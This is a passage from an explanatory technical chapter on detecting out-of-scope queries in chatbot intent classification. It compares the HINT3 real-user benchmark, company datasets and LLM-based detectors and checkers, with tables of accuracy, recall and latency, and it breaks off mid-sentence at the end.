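Crowd workers wrote CLINC150's queries by imagining what they might ask an assistant. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) instead uses messages that real users sent to live chatbots. The chatbots served three clients of Haptik, the company where the researchers worked: a mattress shop (SOFMattress), a fitness supplement shop (Curekart) and an online gaming site (Powerplay11).

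### Three live chatbots

The test sets contain the first messages that users sent over 15 days. For training, domain experts studied past queries and wrote new ones in the style of real users. They wrote no OOD examples, because the possible OOD queries are endless.

| Chatbot | Intents | Training queries | Average per intent | In-scope test queries | OOD test queries | OOD share | Annotator agreement |
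|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 21 | 328 | 16 | 231 | 166 | 42% | 75.8% |
| Curekart | 28 | 600 | 21 | 452 | 539 | 54% | 80.0% |
| Powerplay11 | 59 | 471 | 8 | 275 | 708 | 72% | 73.4% |

CLINC150 has 100 training queries for every intent, and only 18% of its test queries are OOD. HINT3 has far fewer examples per intent, and some intents have many more than others.

The real-user messages contain slang, acronyms, and spelling and grammar mistakes. One mattress customer wrote "Trail option are there" to ask about the shop's 100-night trial. Three of the four commercial and open-source platforms in the study classified this as a question about cash on delivery, and the fourth classified it as one about paying in instalments. Another customer asked about a "20 % discount available on emi" (payment by instalments). The annotators labelled this as a question about offers, but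 all four platforms assigned it the instalment intent, whose training examples also contain "EMI".

Some users mixed languages within a message or wrote in a non-Latin script. Arora and colleagues labelled all such messages OOD, even if the chatbot supported the request. If a customer asks about the trial half in English and half in another language, accepting the message counts as an error, even for a multilingual detector that understands it. The paper doesn't report how many of these messages there were, so their effect on the OOD shares is unclear.

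Other messages were about the pandemic. "Covid19 how can you deliver" is OOD, but all four platforms matched it to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode. The experts had written "Will you be able to deliver here" as an example of that intent. People who write a fixed list of intents can't anticipate events like the pandemic, and a benchmark collected in 2019 couldn't include messages about it.

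The HINT3 team later found some wrong labels and released a corrected version in February 2021. The 2020 results use the original labels.

### Results in 2020

Arora and colleagues tested Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS, Rasa, Haptik's own platform and a fine-tuned BERT. Each system rejected queries when its confidence fell below a threshold. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on the test set itself, so the best scores are somewhat optimistic.

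The best accuracy on each dataset, counting OOD as one more class, was in the low 70s. This is especially poor on Powerplay11, where a chatbot that labeled every message OOD would be right 72% of the time. The best Matthews correlation coefficients ranged from 0.4 to 0.6. A perfect system scores 1 on this measure and one that always gives the same answer scores 0, so the systems had learned something that isn't apparent from accuracy alone.

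Much of the difficulty is in choosing the right intent rather than in deciding when to refuse. At a threshold of 0.1, a system accepts nearly every query, so almost all of its in-scope errors are wrong intents. The table shows in-scope accuracy at this threshold before and after removing near-duplicates from the training queries.

| Chatbot | BERT | Haptik | Dialogflow | Rasa | LUIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
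| SOFMattress | 73.5% → 57.1% | 72.2% → 64.0% | 73.1% → 65.3% | 69.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 49.3% |
| Curekart | 83.6% → 82.3% | 80.3% → 79.8% | 75.0% → 71.2% | 84.0% → 80.5% | 72.5% → 71.6% |
| Powerplay11 | 58.5% → 53.0% | 66.5% → 59.2% | 59.6% → 55.6% | 49.0% → 38.5% | 48.0% → 44.0% |

BERT's in-scope accuracy on CLINC150 was about 96%. On HINT3 it ranged from 58.5% to 83.6%, even with almost no refusals.

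Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either, because every system except LUIS gave high confidence to a significant share of OOD queries on SOFMattress. LUIS avoided this only with lower in-scope accuracy.

### Removing near-duplicate training queries

For the second figure in each cell, Arora and colleagues went through each intent's training queries in order, keeping the first and discarding any later one that meant much the same as a query they had already kept. They treated two queries as meaning much the same if a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another gave a score above 0.6 in both directions. This removed 45% of the training queries for SOFMattress and Powerplay11 and 31% for Curekart.

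"HINT3: Raising the bar for Intent Detection in the Wild" argues that a system that understands its training queries should perform almost as well after some are discarded, because each discarded query has a close equivalent that remains. But BERT lost 16 points on SOFMattress and more than 5 on Powerplay11. The paper concludes that the systems rely on accidental patterns in the wording.

The test only partly supports this, because it also leaves SOFMattress with fewer than nine training queries per intent, and any classifier might do worse with so little data. Removing the same number of queries at random would have separated the two effects, but the study didn't do this. The automatic model may also have discarded queries that weren't true paraphrases. On Curekart, which kept about 15 queries per intent, most systems did only slightly worse.

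### The same detector on benchmark and company data

HINT3's results come from different systems and thresholds than most CLINC150 results. Two studies allow a closer comparison because each applies the same method to several datasets.

Owen and colleagues tested their bi-encoder detectors on CLINC150 and on insurance data from Yellow.ai, using about 4,000 utterances covering 24 intents, plus about 500 OOD samples. The table shows the results for cosine similarity to the nearest training example.

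| Measure | CLINC150 | Yellow.ai insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.6% | 78.9% |
| FPR@90 | 3.0% | 55.9% |
| FPR@95 | 6.2% | 62.8% |
| AUPR | 94.9% | 59.5% |
| F1 | 84.9% | 56.8% |

FPR@90 is the false-positive rate when the detector catches 90% of OOD queries. To catch 95% of them, this detector would have to reject almost two thirds of the supported insurance queries. Neither the share of OOD queries nor the choice of threshold can explain the drop, because AUROC and the two false-positive rates don't depend on them.

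AUROC depended more on the dataset than on the detector. Among detectors trained without OOD examples, the lowest AUROC on CLINC150 (80.9%, for softmax confidence on BERT) was above the highest on the insurance data (80.4%, for Euclidean distance on MPNet without training on pairs). Training on pairs improved results on CLINC150 but brought no clear benefit on the insurance data.

It is unclear whether real users wrote these messages. Owen and colleagues call the data "in-house" and say that four annotators labelled it by majority vote. This suggests that the messages were collected first and labelled afterwards, as chatbot logs would be, but they don't say who wrote them. They also don't report how often the annotators agreed, and the company hasn't released the data. The result is good evidence that a detector can do far worse on a company's data than on CLINC150, but weaker evidence about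 real users.

HINT3 consists of real messages, and its three test sets are among the 13 that *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* uses to test IBM's discounting method. The next table compares the average over all 13 with the average over those three.

| Method | OOD recall, all → HINT3 | OOD recall at 5% false positives, all → HINT3 | In-scope accuracy, all → HINT3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra OOD class | 64.8% → 41.2% | – | 90.4% → 74.7% |
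| Highest intent confidence | 65.2% → 43.7% | 55.6% → 26.3% | 85.9% → 75.1% |
| Yes-or-no detector | 74.2% → 38.4% | 69.7% → 21.2% | 86.9% → 72.7% |
| Discounting | 79.3% → 54.9% | 72.8% → 29.0% | 86.4% → 69.4% |

The drop from 79.3% to 54.9% understates the difference, because the higher figure includes HINT3. Without it, the other ten test sets average 86.6%.

The ranking of methods also changes on HINT3. At a false-positive rate of 5%, discounting's lead over plain confidence shrinks from 17 points to less than three, and the yes-or-no detector goes from 14 points ahead of plain confidence to five points behind. A developer who used the overall average to choose between the detector and plain confidence would therefore have picked the worse method for HINT3, at least at that false-positive rate.

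IBM's researchers also changed the dataset by holding out some of HINT3's intents as near-OOD, which made 166 in-scope test queries OOD. They classed the 1,413 user messages that were already OOD as far-OOD. The far-OOD label is misleading, because the HINT3 paper describes these messages as relevant to each business. For example, "Can diabetic patient have it", from the supplement shop, would ordinarily count as near-OOD. Three of the eight test sets behind IBM's far-OOD results come from HINT3, so the reported 71.4% recall on far-OOD queries probably understates how well discounting detects unrelated ones.

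Both studies keep the method fixed but change everything about the data at once, so they show that the gap exists but not which difference between the datasets causes it. More controlled experiments can test some of the possible causes separately.

### Unfamiliar wording

In HINT3, experts wrote the training queries and customers wrote the test queries. Different people also wrote the training and test queries in CLINC150, but all of them were crowd workers doing the same tasks.

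Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, isolated the effect of wording. They trained detectors on 100 CLINC150 queries for each of 14 intents and tested them twice. Both tests used the same 1,000 OOD queries, but one took its 420 in-scope queries from CLINC150 and the other took them from matching intents in different public datasets. For the weather intent, for example, CLINC150 has "how does the weather feel", while another dataset has "should i take my raincoat with me now".

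| Detector | Overall accuracy, CLINC150 wording | Overall accuracy, other wording | Fall in in-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 91.2% | 84.2% | 24 points |
| Cosine similarity | 94.4% | 86.0% | 28 points |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% | 86.9% | 28 points |
| Synthetic outliers | 95.7% | 83.2% | 42 points |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the study's design. The OOD queries are identical, so any extra errors must come from the in-scope queries. For Mahalanobis distance, an 8.3-point fall in accuracy over 1,420 queries means about 118 more errors, or 28% of the 420 in-scope queries. Of the seven detectors in the study, the synthetic-outlier method by Zhan and colleagues was the most accurate on familiar wording and the second least accurate on unfamiliar wording. It may have learned to treat anything unlike its training queries as OOD.

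Most of the errors seem to come from refusals. When the Mahalanobis system had to choose a supported intent for every query, it misclassified only two of the unfamiliar queries about dates. When it could also refuse, it got 24 wrong. The classifier still recognised these queries, but they were far enough from the training examples for the system to treat them as OOD.

This probably partly explains HINT3's results, though the queries in this experiment don't come from live chatbots and the 14 intents are easy to tell apart. It can't explain them fully, because HINT3's classifiers often chose the wrong intent even when they accepted nearly every query.

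Chatty phrasing seems to matter less. In *The Hidden States Cookbook*, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) added artificial greetings, polite phrases and off-topic remarks to CLINC150. They used a language model with one billion parameters and compared several ways of combining its word vectors into a single query vector. Without an additional filtering step, F1 changed by less than one point in either direction, which is within the variation between training runs. But they appear to have trained separately on the noisy version, so the models could learn to ignore the additions. The tidy examples that experts write for a chatbot don't include such additions. The experiment also provides little evidence about misspellings like "trail", which change the words that carry the request.

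### Fewer and less balanced examples

Larson and colleagues varied the amount of training data within CLINC150 while keeping the test queries the same. This hardly affected BERT with a confidence threshold, but OOD recall for the small network that uses precomputed sentence embeddings fell from 49.1% with 100 examples per intent to 32.4% with 50, and to 13.3% when the number varied between 25 and 100 across intents. In-scope accuracy stayed above 91% throughout, so uneven training data can severely weaken OOD detection in some classifiers that still classify supported queries well.

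Even the smallest intents in that experiment had 25 examples, more than the average in any HINT3 dataset. In tests that Zhang and colleagues built from banking queries, RoBERTa had only five examples for each of ten intents, yet it detected 97.0% of far-OOD queries with an in-scope accuracy of 83.8%. Having few examples therefore doesn't by itself make unrelated queries hard to detect.

Having few training examples is a bigger problem when there are many similar intents. In the same study, BERT trained on ten examples for each of 50 intents from BANKING77 had an in-scope accuracy of 64.2% on the far-OOD test. Its recall and precision imply that it refused about 21% of in-scope queries and gave another 15% the wrong intent. If it had never refused, it would have got between 15% and 36% wrong, depending on how many of the refused queries it got right. On Powerplay11, with 59 intents and an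 average of eight examples each, BERT got 41.5% wrong. Scarce data and many similar intents could therefore account for much of Powerplay11's poor in-scope accuracy, even without the spelling and slang of real users.

The quality of the examples may also matter. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) attribute their system's low in-scope accuracy on Powerplay11 to the dataset's training set, which they describe as lower in quality. They didn't test this by improving the examples.

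### More near-OOD queries

Users of a mattress shop's chatbot mostly ask about mattresses, so their unsupported questions tend to be near-OOD. For example, in SOFMattress, "If I order now do i get 20% discount in lockdown period" is OOD, while "Any other offers" is in-scope. CLINC150's OOD queries cover many subjects, so few are closely related to any one business.

In the five-example version of the banking test by Zhang and colleagues, RoBERTa's recall was 97.0% for far-OOD queries and 78.4% for near-OOD ones. The supported intents and training data were the same in both tests. The threshold was almost certainly the same too, because in-scope accuracy was 83.8% in both. The 19-point difference therefore comes from the OOD queries.

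Near-OOD queries are a likely reason for HINT3's low recall, but nobody has labelled its OOD messages by how close they are to the supported intents, so the size of the effect is unknown. Near-OOD queries may also make detection harder on the insurance data. When Owen and colleagues trained softmax confidence on MPNet with OOD examples, AUROC on the insurance data rose only from 69.0% to 73.8%. The gain was 31 points on SNIPS, where training and test share the same few OOD intents. The small gain on the insurance data could mean that its OOD queries are varied, that they lie very close to supported ones, or that the labels are inconsistent.

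### Overlapping intents and uncertain labels

HINT3's intents range from general to very specific. SOFMattress has one intent for offers and another for the 100-night trial offer, and a customer's question about the trial could reasonably fit either. Arora and colleagues merged highly similar intents, but they still name unclear and overlapping intents as a major reason annotators disagreed on 20–27% of the queries.

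The boundary between in-scope and OOD can be unclear too. Powerplay11 has an intent for chatting with an agent, and its training examples include complaints such as "My transaction is incorrect". "Suddenly balance gone" is in-scope under this intent, but "Application is not responding during team joining" is OOD. A human agent would presumably deal with both. To separate them, a detector would have to learn which complaints the business chose to include, and eight training examples may not be enough for that.

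None of these studies isolates the effect of overlap. An experiment could merge HINT3's overlapping intents and retrain the same systems, or have experts rewrite the definitions and relabel the test queries. There is weak evidence that overlap lowers accuracy, because BANKING77 has more similar intents than the small banking test and much lower in-scope accuracy. But BANKING77 also has five times as many intents, and its queries come from a different source.

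Disagreement between annotators also limits the achievable score, though the limit is higher than the agreement rate. Suppose two annotators are equally accurate, make errors independently, and never make the same mistake. If they agree 75.8% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, because 0.87 × 0.87 is about 0.76. The same calculation gives 89% for Curekart and 86% for Powerplay11. Domain experts settled the disagreements, so a careful annotator might match the final labels in 86–89% of cases. The best systems in 2020 were at least ten points below that.

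Some measures, such as FPR@95, are very sensitive to wrong labels. A detector that perfectly separates supported and unsupported queries would have an AUROC of 90% on test data where a random 10% of the labels in each group are wrong. It would catch 90% of the queries labelled OOD at a false-positive rate of 10%. The other 10% are actually supported, and the detector can't distinguish them from other supported queries. To reach 95% recall, it would have to flag half of all truly supported queries, so its FPR@95 would be 55%.

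Random label errors on the scale of this example can't explain the 63% FPR@95 on the insurance data. At 90% recall, the cosine detector refused 56% of the in-scope queries, while the perfect detector in the example refuses only 10%. Errors concentrated among borderline queries might explain more of the result, but checking this would require each annotator's labels.

### Real-user datasets from 2025 and 2026

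HINT3 is still in use. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) includes all three of its chatbots in an evaluation of 41 models. The prompt requires the model to choose exactly one label from a list, so the evaluation appears to measure classification more than refusal.

Newer collections of real messages are larger but less suited to OOD detection. *From Synthetic to Native* (2026) presents about 30,000 customer-service queries from a logistics company, in languages including English, Spanish and Arabic. The dataset excludes malformed queries and messages without a clear intent, and its list of intents was refined partly to make them easier to separate. Annotators agreed on 95% of a double-labelled sample, compared with 73–80% in HINT3. The cleaning probably explains some of that difference, and it also removed many of the messages that would be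 hardest for a detector.

*Few-Shot Query Intent Detection via Relation-Aware Prompt Learning* (2025) uses queries that a company's chatbot platform received between January and June 2024. People labelled the 20,000 evaluation queries. The paper also uses conversations from a public ChatGPT dataset, but GPT-4 Turbo assigned the 10,000 evaluation labels for that dataset, so a high score on it partly reflects agreement with that model. The paper uses both datasets mainly to test how well a system learns intents from a few examples.

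Zaera and colleagues built the most relevant new dataset but haven't released it, to protect users' privacy. They took 6,492 utterances from past conversations with a deployed dialogue system and labelled them by hand with 42 intents. Detection was difficult on this data too. Even with a fine-tuned language model checking every query, OOD recall was 69.8% and precision was 50.8%. Bogachov and colleagues used BANKING77 as a stand-in for questions about manufacturing supplies because their industry partner, Axya, couldn't share customer conversations for privacy, legal and contractual reasons.

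## Large language models as detectors and second checkers

Most detectors reduce a query to a score and compare it with a threshold. A large language model can instead take the query and the list of intents as input and answer in words. It has learned from ordinary text that "when is my water bill due" is a request for a date, even if none of a bank's training examples distinguish such requests from others.

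Developers use large language models in two ways. In the first, the model gets the full list of intents plus "none of these" and picks one. In the second, a small classifier proposes an intent, such as "bill balance", and the language model only checks whether the query belongs to it. The second design needs a much shorter prompt, but a checker that can only answer yes or no can't replace a wrong proposal with the right intent. If the classifier is right about 95% of supported queries and the checker confirms 96% of those, about 91% of supported queries are accepted with the correct intent.

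### Choosing from the whole list

*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) tested seven Claude and Mistral models on data from HINT3's three chatbots and on three sets of shopping queries from Amazon. The prompt described each intent and included the training examples most similar to the query. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a sentence encoder using artificial OOD examples, made by deleting keywords or replacing them with random letters.

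Claude 3 Haiku had an average F1 of 73.6% and an average OOD recall of 60.1%, compared with 65.8% and 48.9% for the encoder. On Powerplay11, however, the encoder caught 66.5% of OOD queries, more than any of the seven language models. Haiku took about 1.7 seconds per query, compared with 0.03 for the encoder.

To save time, the researchers also tried sending a query to the language model only when repeated runs of the encoder disagreed about the intent. They ran the encoder up to 20 times per query, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. With Haiku, this routing cut the average response time by 45% but lowered F1 from 73.6% to 69.7%.

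In a controlled experiment with 20 narrow shopping intents, the researchers merged some of them into broader ones and varied how many the system supported. Broader intents and longer lists both made OOD detection worse, more so for the language models than for the encoder. This casts doubt on using a language model as the detector for an assistant with 150 intents, and Sali and Toraman cite it as a motivation for using one as a second checker.

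### A classifier proposes and GPT-4o checks

Sali and Toraman tested both designs with GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024. In the first, they presented each intent as a tool and added another tool named "fallback". The model had to call one of these tools, so the software could always read its answer. In the second, a small classifier proposed an intent, and they gave GPT-4o up to 45 examples of that intent and asked whether the query matched it. If GPT-4o answered no, the query was classed as OOD.

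The checking prompt has three versions. The balanced version asks whether the query matches the proposed intent. The OOD-focused version tells the model to watch for subtle differences. The contrastive version also includes example queries from the intents the classifier ranked second and third, presented as similar queries that don't belong to the proposed intent.

The table shows results with half the intents held out. The first row is for the small classifier alone, which rejects queries when its confidence is below 0.9.

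| Method | CLINC150, in-scope F1 | CLINC150, OOD recall | BANKING77, in-scope F1 | BANKING77, OOD recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 95.9% | 56.0% | 92.7% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o chooses, intent names only | 88.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o chooses, up to 45 examples per intent | 95.7% | 85.6% | 90.7% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o checks, balanced | 95.8% | 96.8% | 93.0% | 62.7% |
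| GPT-4o checks, suspicious | 90.5% | 99.4% | 89.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o checks, contrastive | 95.5% | 96.4% | 93.3% | 70.7% |

In-scope F1 here seems to be calculated only on in-scope queries, since a classifier that accepts 44% of the OOD queries could hardly score 95.9% if those errors counted against it. It is therefore a fairly direct measure of how well the system serves users with in-scope queries, unlike the F1 on known intents in many other papers.

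On CLINC150, the balanced check raises OOD recall by 41 points over the classifier alone, with almost no loss of performance on supported queries. Part of the gain comes from the classifier's fixed cut-off of 0.9, which was not tuned for this dataset. But the check's recall is also 11 points higher than GPT-4o's when GPT-4o chooses from the intent list with the same number of examples per intent.

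Whether the suspicious prompt is worthwhile depends on the dataset. The published recall and OOD F1 imply that on CLINC150 it raises recall by 2.6 points but also raises the false-positive rate from about 4% to 13%. With equal numbers of OOD and in-scope queries, as in this test, a miss would have to be 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using the prompt. If only 10% of queries were OOD, a miss would have to be about 30 times as bad. On BANKING77, the prompt raises recall by 21 points and the false-positive rate by about 7 points, so even with 10% OOD queries a miss would only have to be three times as bad.

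The choice of language model also matters less when the model only checks one proposed intent, which is easier than comparing 75. With ten examples per intent, Llama 3.1 70B caught 56.8% of CLINC150's OOD queries when it chose from the list, while GPT-4o caught 87.1%. As checkers with the balanced prompt, Llama caught 95.1% and GPT-4o caught 96.8%.

Long intent lists also reduce recall less when the model checks than when it chooses from the list. In another test, Sali and Toraman held out a quarter of CLINC150's intents and raised the number of known ones from 37 to 112. GPT-4o's recall fell from 91.0% to 78.1% when it chose from the list and from 97.9% to 94.9% when it checked.

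### The same methods on company data

Sali, who works at the Turkish speech-technology company Sestek, and Toraman also used three in-house datasets from real banking, insurance and telecom applications. Three experts had cleaned the data, so it may be tidier than raw traffic. Each cell in the next table gives in-scope F1, then OOD recall, again with half of the intents held out.

| Method | Banking | Insurance | Telecom |
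|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with threshold | 74.7%, 81.7% | 72.3%, 85.6% | 66.3%, 86.3% |
| GPT-4o chooses, up to 45 examples per intent | 90.2%, 84.5% | 90.5%, 72.2% | 76.7%, 80.4% |
| GPT-4o checks, balanced | 87.3%, 84.6% | 86.4%, 79.8% | 83.1%, 83.4% |
| GPT-4o checks, suspicious | 81.4%, 94.0% | 82.3%, 85.6% | 75.6%, 93.0% |
| GPT-4o checks, contrastive | 87.7%, 89.6% | 85.7%, 90.2% | 82.3%, 88.5% |

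The classifier's OOD recall is much higher here than on CLINC150, but only because it rejects more queries of every kind. If about half of the test queries are OOD, its scores imply that it rejects 25–32% of supported queries, compared with 3% on CLINC150. It rejects so many because a classifier trained on a handful of examples is seldom more than 90% confident in any prediction. The contrastive check lowers the false-positive rate to 12–14% and catches more OOD queries on all three datasets.

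Sali and Toraman attribute the lower scores mostly to the small number of training examples. The banking data has an average of ten examples per intent and the other two datasets have five, while CLINC150 has 100. They add that the uneven number of examples across intents particularly hurts the small classifier and any system that relies on its proposals.

This explanation is convincing for the classifier but probably incomplete for GPT-4o. With at most ten examples per intent in the prompt, GPT-4o had an OOD F1 of 90.6% on CLINC150 and 86.9% on the bank's data, so a gap remains when the prompts are of similar size. Some of the bank's intents had fewer than ten examples, which may account for part of the gap. On BANKING77, which has plenty of examples, GPT-4o scored only 68.9%. Sali and Toraman attribute that result to wrong labels and to examples that would fit more than one intent, and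 the bank's data may have the same faults. Rerunning the test on CLINC150 with only five examples per intent would help to separate these causes.

### UDRIL: checking only the uncertain queries

Sali and Toraman's design sends every message to the language model, even when the classifier is almost certainly right. Zaera and colleagues avoid this with UDRIL, which they built around the intent classifier of a dialogue system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day.

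The classifier, a small version of BERT, first ranks the supported intents. NNK-Means then measures how unfamiliar the query's embedding is. During training, it learns a set of typical embeddings. For a new query, it rebuilds the embedding as closely as possible from a weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, and uses the remaining error as the uncertainty score. As a simplified example, suppose the typical embeddings are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A weighted sum of them can equal (0.6, 0.8, 0) exactly, but it can't come close to (0.6, 0, 0.8) because the third number in both is 0, so the error is large.

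If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the system uses the classifier's top intent. Otherwise, it gives the query to Llama 3.1 8B with descriptions of the classifier's three best guesses, and the language model picks one or answers that none fits. The language model can therefore correct a wrong first guess if the right intent is second or third. Zaera and colleagues tried τ values of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Lower values send more queries to the language model.

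The classifier itself has no OOD class, so the system accepts every OOD query that it doesn't send on:

OOD recall = share of OOD queries routed × share of those that the language model rejects

On Curekart, the share of OOD queries routed to the language model ranged from 70% at the highest threshold to 96% at the lowest. At the lowest threshold, OOD recall was 74.4%, so the language model rejected about 78% of the OOD queries it received and accounted for most of the misses.

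### Teaching the model to answer "none of these"

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama without any real OOD queries. They used five training queries per intent, each of them twice. For example, "what do I owe for water" might first appear with the classifier's guesses "bill balance", "pay bill" and "bill due", where the correct answer is "bill balance". It would then appear with three randomly chosen wrong intents, such as "transfer money", "report fraud" and "tell a joke", where the correct answer is "none of these".

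These artificial cases are probably easier than real ones, because when a customer asks for an unsupported service, the classifier offers the three closest intents rather than three random ones. The model could also learn the shortcut of checking whether the intents are related to each other, since the classifier's guesses tend to be and random intents usually aren't. Choosing the wrong intents from the classifier's top guesses would make training more realistic.

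The next table compares UDRIL at its lowest threshold with two methods that Arora, Jain and Merugu tested on HINT3. In the first, Mistral 7B chooses from the whole list. In the second, it must pick a supported intent, and the system then compares the model's internal representation of the query with those of that intent's training examples. Each cell gives in-scope accuracy followed by OOD recall.

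| Method | SOFMattress | Curekart | Powerplay11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B chooses from the list | 84.2%, 46.5% | 86.3%, 37.6% | 68.9%, 20.5% |
| Mistral 7B picks, then comparison | 76.7%, 71.5% | 73.6%, 78.2% | 41.1%, 95.0% |
| UDRIL | 75.9%, 84.0% | 83.0%, 74.4% | 55.7%, 74.8% |

Separating the OOD decision from the choice of intent helps on all three chatbots, but it worsens results for users with supported queries. UDRIL's average F1 is 76.1%, slightly above the comparison method (75.2%) and Claude 3 Haiku (74.5%). Its lead over the comparison method comes from SOFMattress and Curekart. On Powerplay11, where most queries are OOD, the comparison method has the higher F1 (73.9% against 71.0%) because it catches nearly all OOD queries, although it handles only 41% of supported queries correctly.

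When the language model checked all 6,492 utterances from Zaera and colleagues' own deployed system, fine-tuning it raised OOD recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and in-scope accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision hardly changed, from 51.4% to 50.8%. For every 100 OOD queries, correct flags rose from 40 to 70 and false alarms from 38 to 68, or one more false alarm for each additional OOD query caught. Users with in-scope queries still did better overall because the fine-tuned model chose the right intent more often.

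So about half of the refusals were wrong even after fine-tuning, far from the near-perfect results on CLINC150. Checking more queries didn't help either, as F1 over all classes was 85.7% at the middle threshold and 85.0% when the language model checked everything. Without fine-tuning, F1 fell from 83.1% at the highest threshold to 74.8% with full checking, so the 8-billion-parameter model wrongly overruled the classifier more often than it corrected it.

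### How the wording of the prompt shifts the errors

Sali and Toraman's suspicious prompt works much like a stricter threshold. Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology studied this effect in *Prompting for the Unknown*, using four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With an implicit prompt, the model must name the query's intent or answer "unknown" if unsure. With an explicit prompt, it decides only whether the query is an outlier, and it needs a second prompt to pick the intent.

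On CLINC150, BANKING77 and a third dataset, with 20% of the intents unknown, the implicit prompts gave higher precision in almost every paired comparison. The explicit prompt without examples of unknown queries gave higher recall and F1 than the implicit prompts. Grote and colleagues suggest that asking about outliers makes the model more likely to predict one and to look for ways the query differs. With an implicit prompt, "unknown" is one of the listed answers, so the model picks it only when the mismatch is large.

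Grote and colleagues also found that language models and small classifiers miss different OOD queries. The majority vote of the four language models, using implicit prompts, caught 42% of the OOD queries, and the majority vote of three small classifiers caught 38%. At least one of the two groups caught 61%. A system that refused whenever either group did would therefore have much higher recall, but it would also produce the false alarms of both groups. They didn't test such a system, but suggest that one way to use the difference is to send queries to a person when the two groups disagree.

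### Checking the refusals

A second checker can also review queries the system has already refused. Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, collected such queries from a German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. Over six months, 6–7% of all requests triggered the fallback. After removing duplicates and mid-dialogue replies, they labelled 3,030 utterances.

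| What the refused utterance was | Share |
|---|---|
| Background speech or accidental activation | 70.6% |
| Clear request that the assistant supports | 24.1% |
| Clear request that it doesn't support | 3.4% |
| Unclear or multiple requests | 1.9% |

Nearly a quarter of these refusals were false positives. Only 103 of the utterances were clear requests for something unsupported, the kind of query that benchmarks mostly contain. In most other cases nobody was talking to the assistant, so replying "I can't help with that" would be an annoying error.

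Schneider and colleagues compared language models with simple classifiers trained on sentence embeddings. For separating intended from unintended speech, the best classifier had an F1 of 85.2%, and the best language model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, had 81.8%. For sorting the intended requests into 18 skills and two fallback labels, the corresponding scores were 81.0% and 72.7%. The comparison favours the classifiers because they were trained on labelled fallback utterances, while the language models had at most a few examples. The researchers also tested only small language models, because the assistant has to respond quickly and cheaply.

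Limiting the language models to five likely skills, much as UDRIL limits its model to three intents, lowered F1 by about five points for two of the three models and raised it by three for the third. A shortlist can omit the right skill, though the study didn't measure how often this happened. UDRIL fine-tunes its model to work with a shortlist, but these models had no such training.

Schneider and colleagues consider running the wrong skill or responding to background speech a serious error, and asking an unnecessary clarifying question a minor one. They would therefore use a language model mainly to write clarifying questions, after a classifier has decided that one is needed.

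### Results with newer models

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku are now well behind current models. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) tested newer models on 600 in-scope and 200 OOD queries from CLINC150, with all 150 intents as options. The models included Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option without writing text.

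The researchers tried three ways of rejecting out-of-scope queries. One adds an "out of scope" option to the list of intents. Another flags a query when the model's highest probability falls below a threshold, set so that about 5% of the in-scope queries it answers get the wrong intent. The third combines the two. The table shows OOD recall.

| Model | "Out of scope" option | Threshold | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
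| Qwen3.6-27B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.5% | 67.0% | 83.0% |
| Jev | 58.5% | 69.0% | 80.5% |

The combination works best for all three models. However, a threshold that controls errors on supported queries doesn't control how many OOD queries get through. With the threshold alone, Gemma answered 95% of in-scope queries and Qwen 87%, so Qwen's higher recall comes with more refusals of supported requests. Jev chose the "out of scope" option for only 0.3% of in-scope queries, which suggests it could choose that option more often without refusing many supported requests.

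Not all newer models refuse well. Mistral Small 24B and Qwen3-14B chose the refusal option for at most 30% of OOD queries. Letting Qwen3.6-27B reason before answering lowered its share from about 88% to 66.5%. The wording of the option may also matter, since another evaluation that Rafe and Das cite found a recall of 77.6% for Jev.

How the software reads the model's answer also affects the results. When Rafe and Das asked Qwen3.6-27B to write out its choice and probabilities, it added a description to the option's name in 160 of 600 replies, and the software couldn't match those replies to an option. Accepting them raised the measured accuracy from 68.3% to 90.7%. Sali and Toraman's forced tool calls avoid this problem, as does reading the model's internal probability for each option.

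Training on the task still gives the best separation. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder with under half a billion parameters, had an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 93.2% for Qwen3.6-27B. DeBERTa's score is about the same as the best bi-encoder's on the full test set. Rafe and Das didn't test the largest current models, which might do better, but there is little room for improvement on CLINC150.

Large language models have a clearer advantage when the list of intents changes often. Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps. RoBERTa trained on the first app's intents was 96.8% accurate on that app and scored zero on the second, because it could only output intents from the first. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only each app's list of intents, reached about 94% on both. For a company that launches a new assistant every week, not having to train a classifier for each one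 may matter more than a few points of AUROC.

### Cost and response time

In the same study, Haiku 4.5 took a median of 981 milliseconds per query, and 5% of queries took longer than 1.8 seconds. RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds. Haiku cost $0.25 per 1,000 queries. If a conversation with a member of staff costs $5, avoiding one needless handover pays for 20,000 checks. Delay is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than price, especially for voice assistants. IBM's platform allowed only 10 milliseconds for its whole language-understanding pipeline.

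Routing shortens the average wait:

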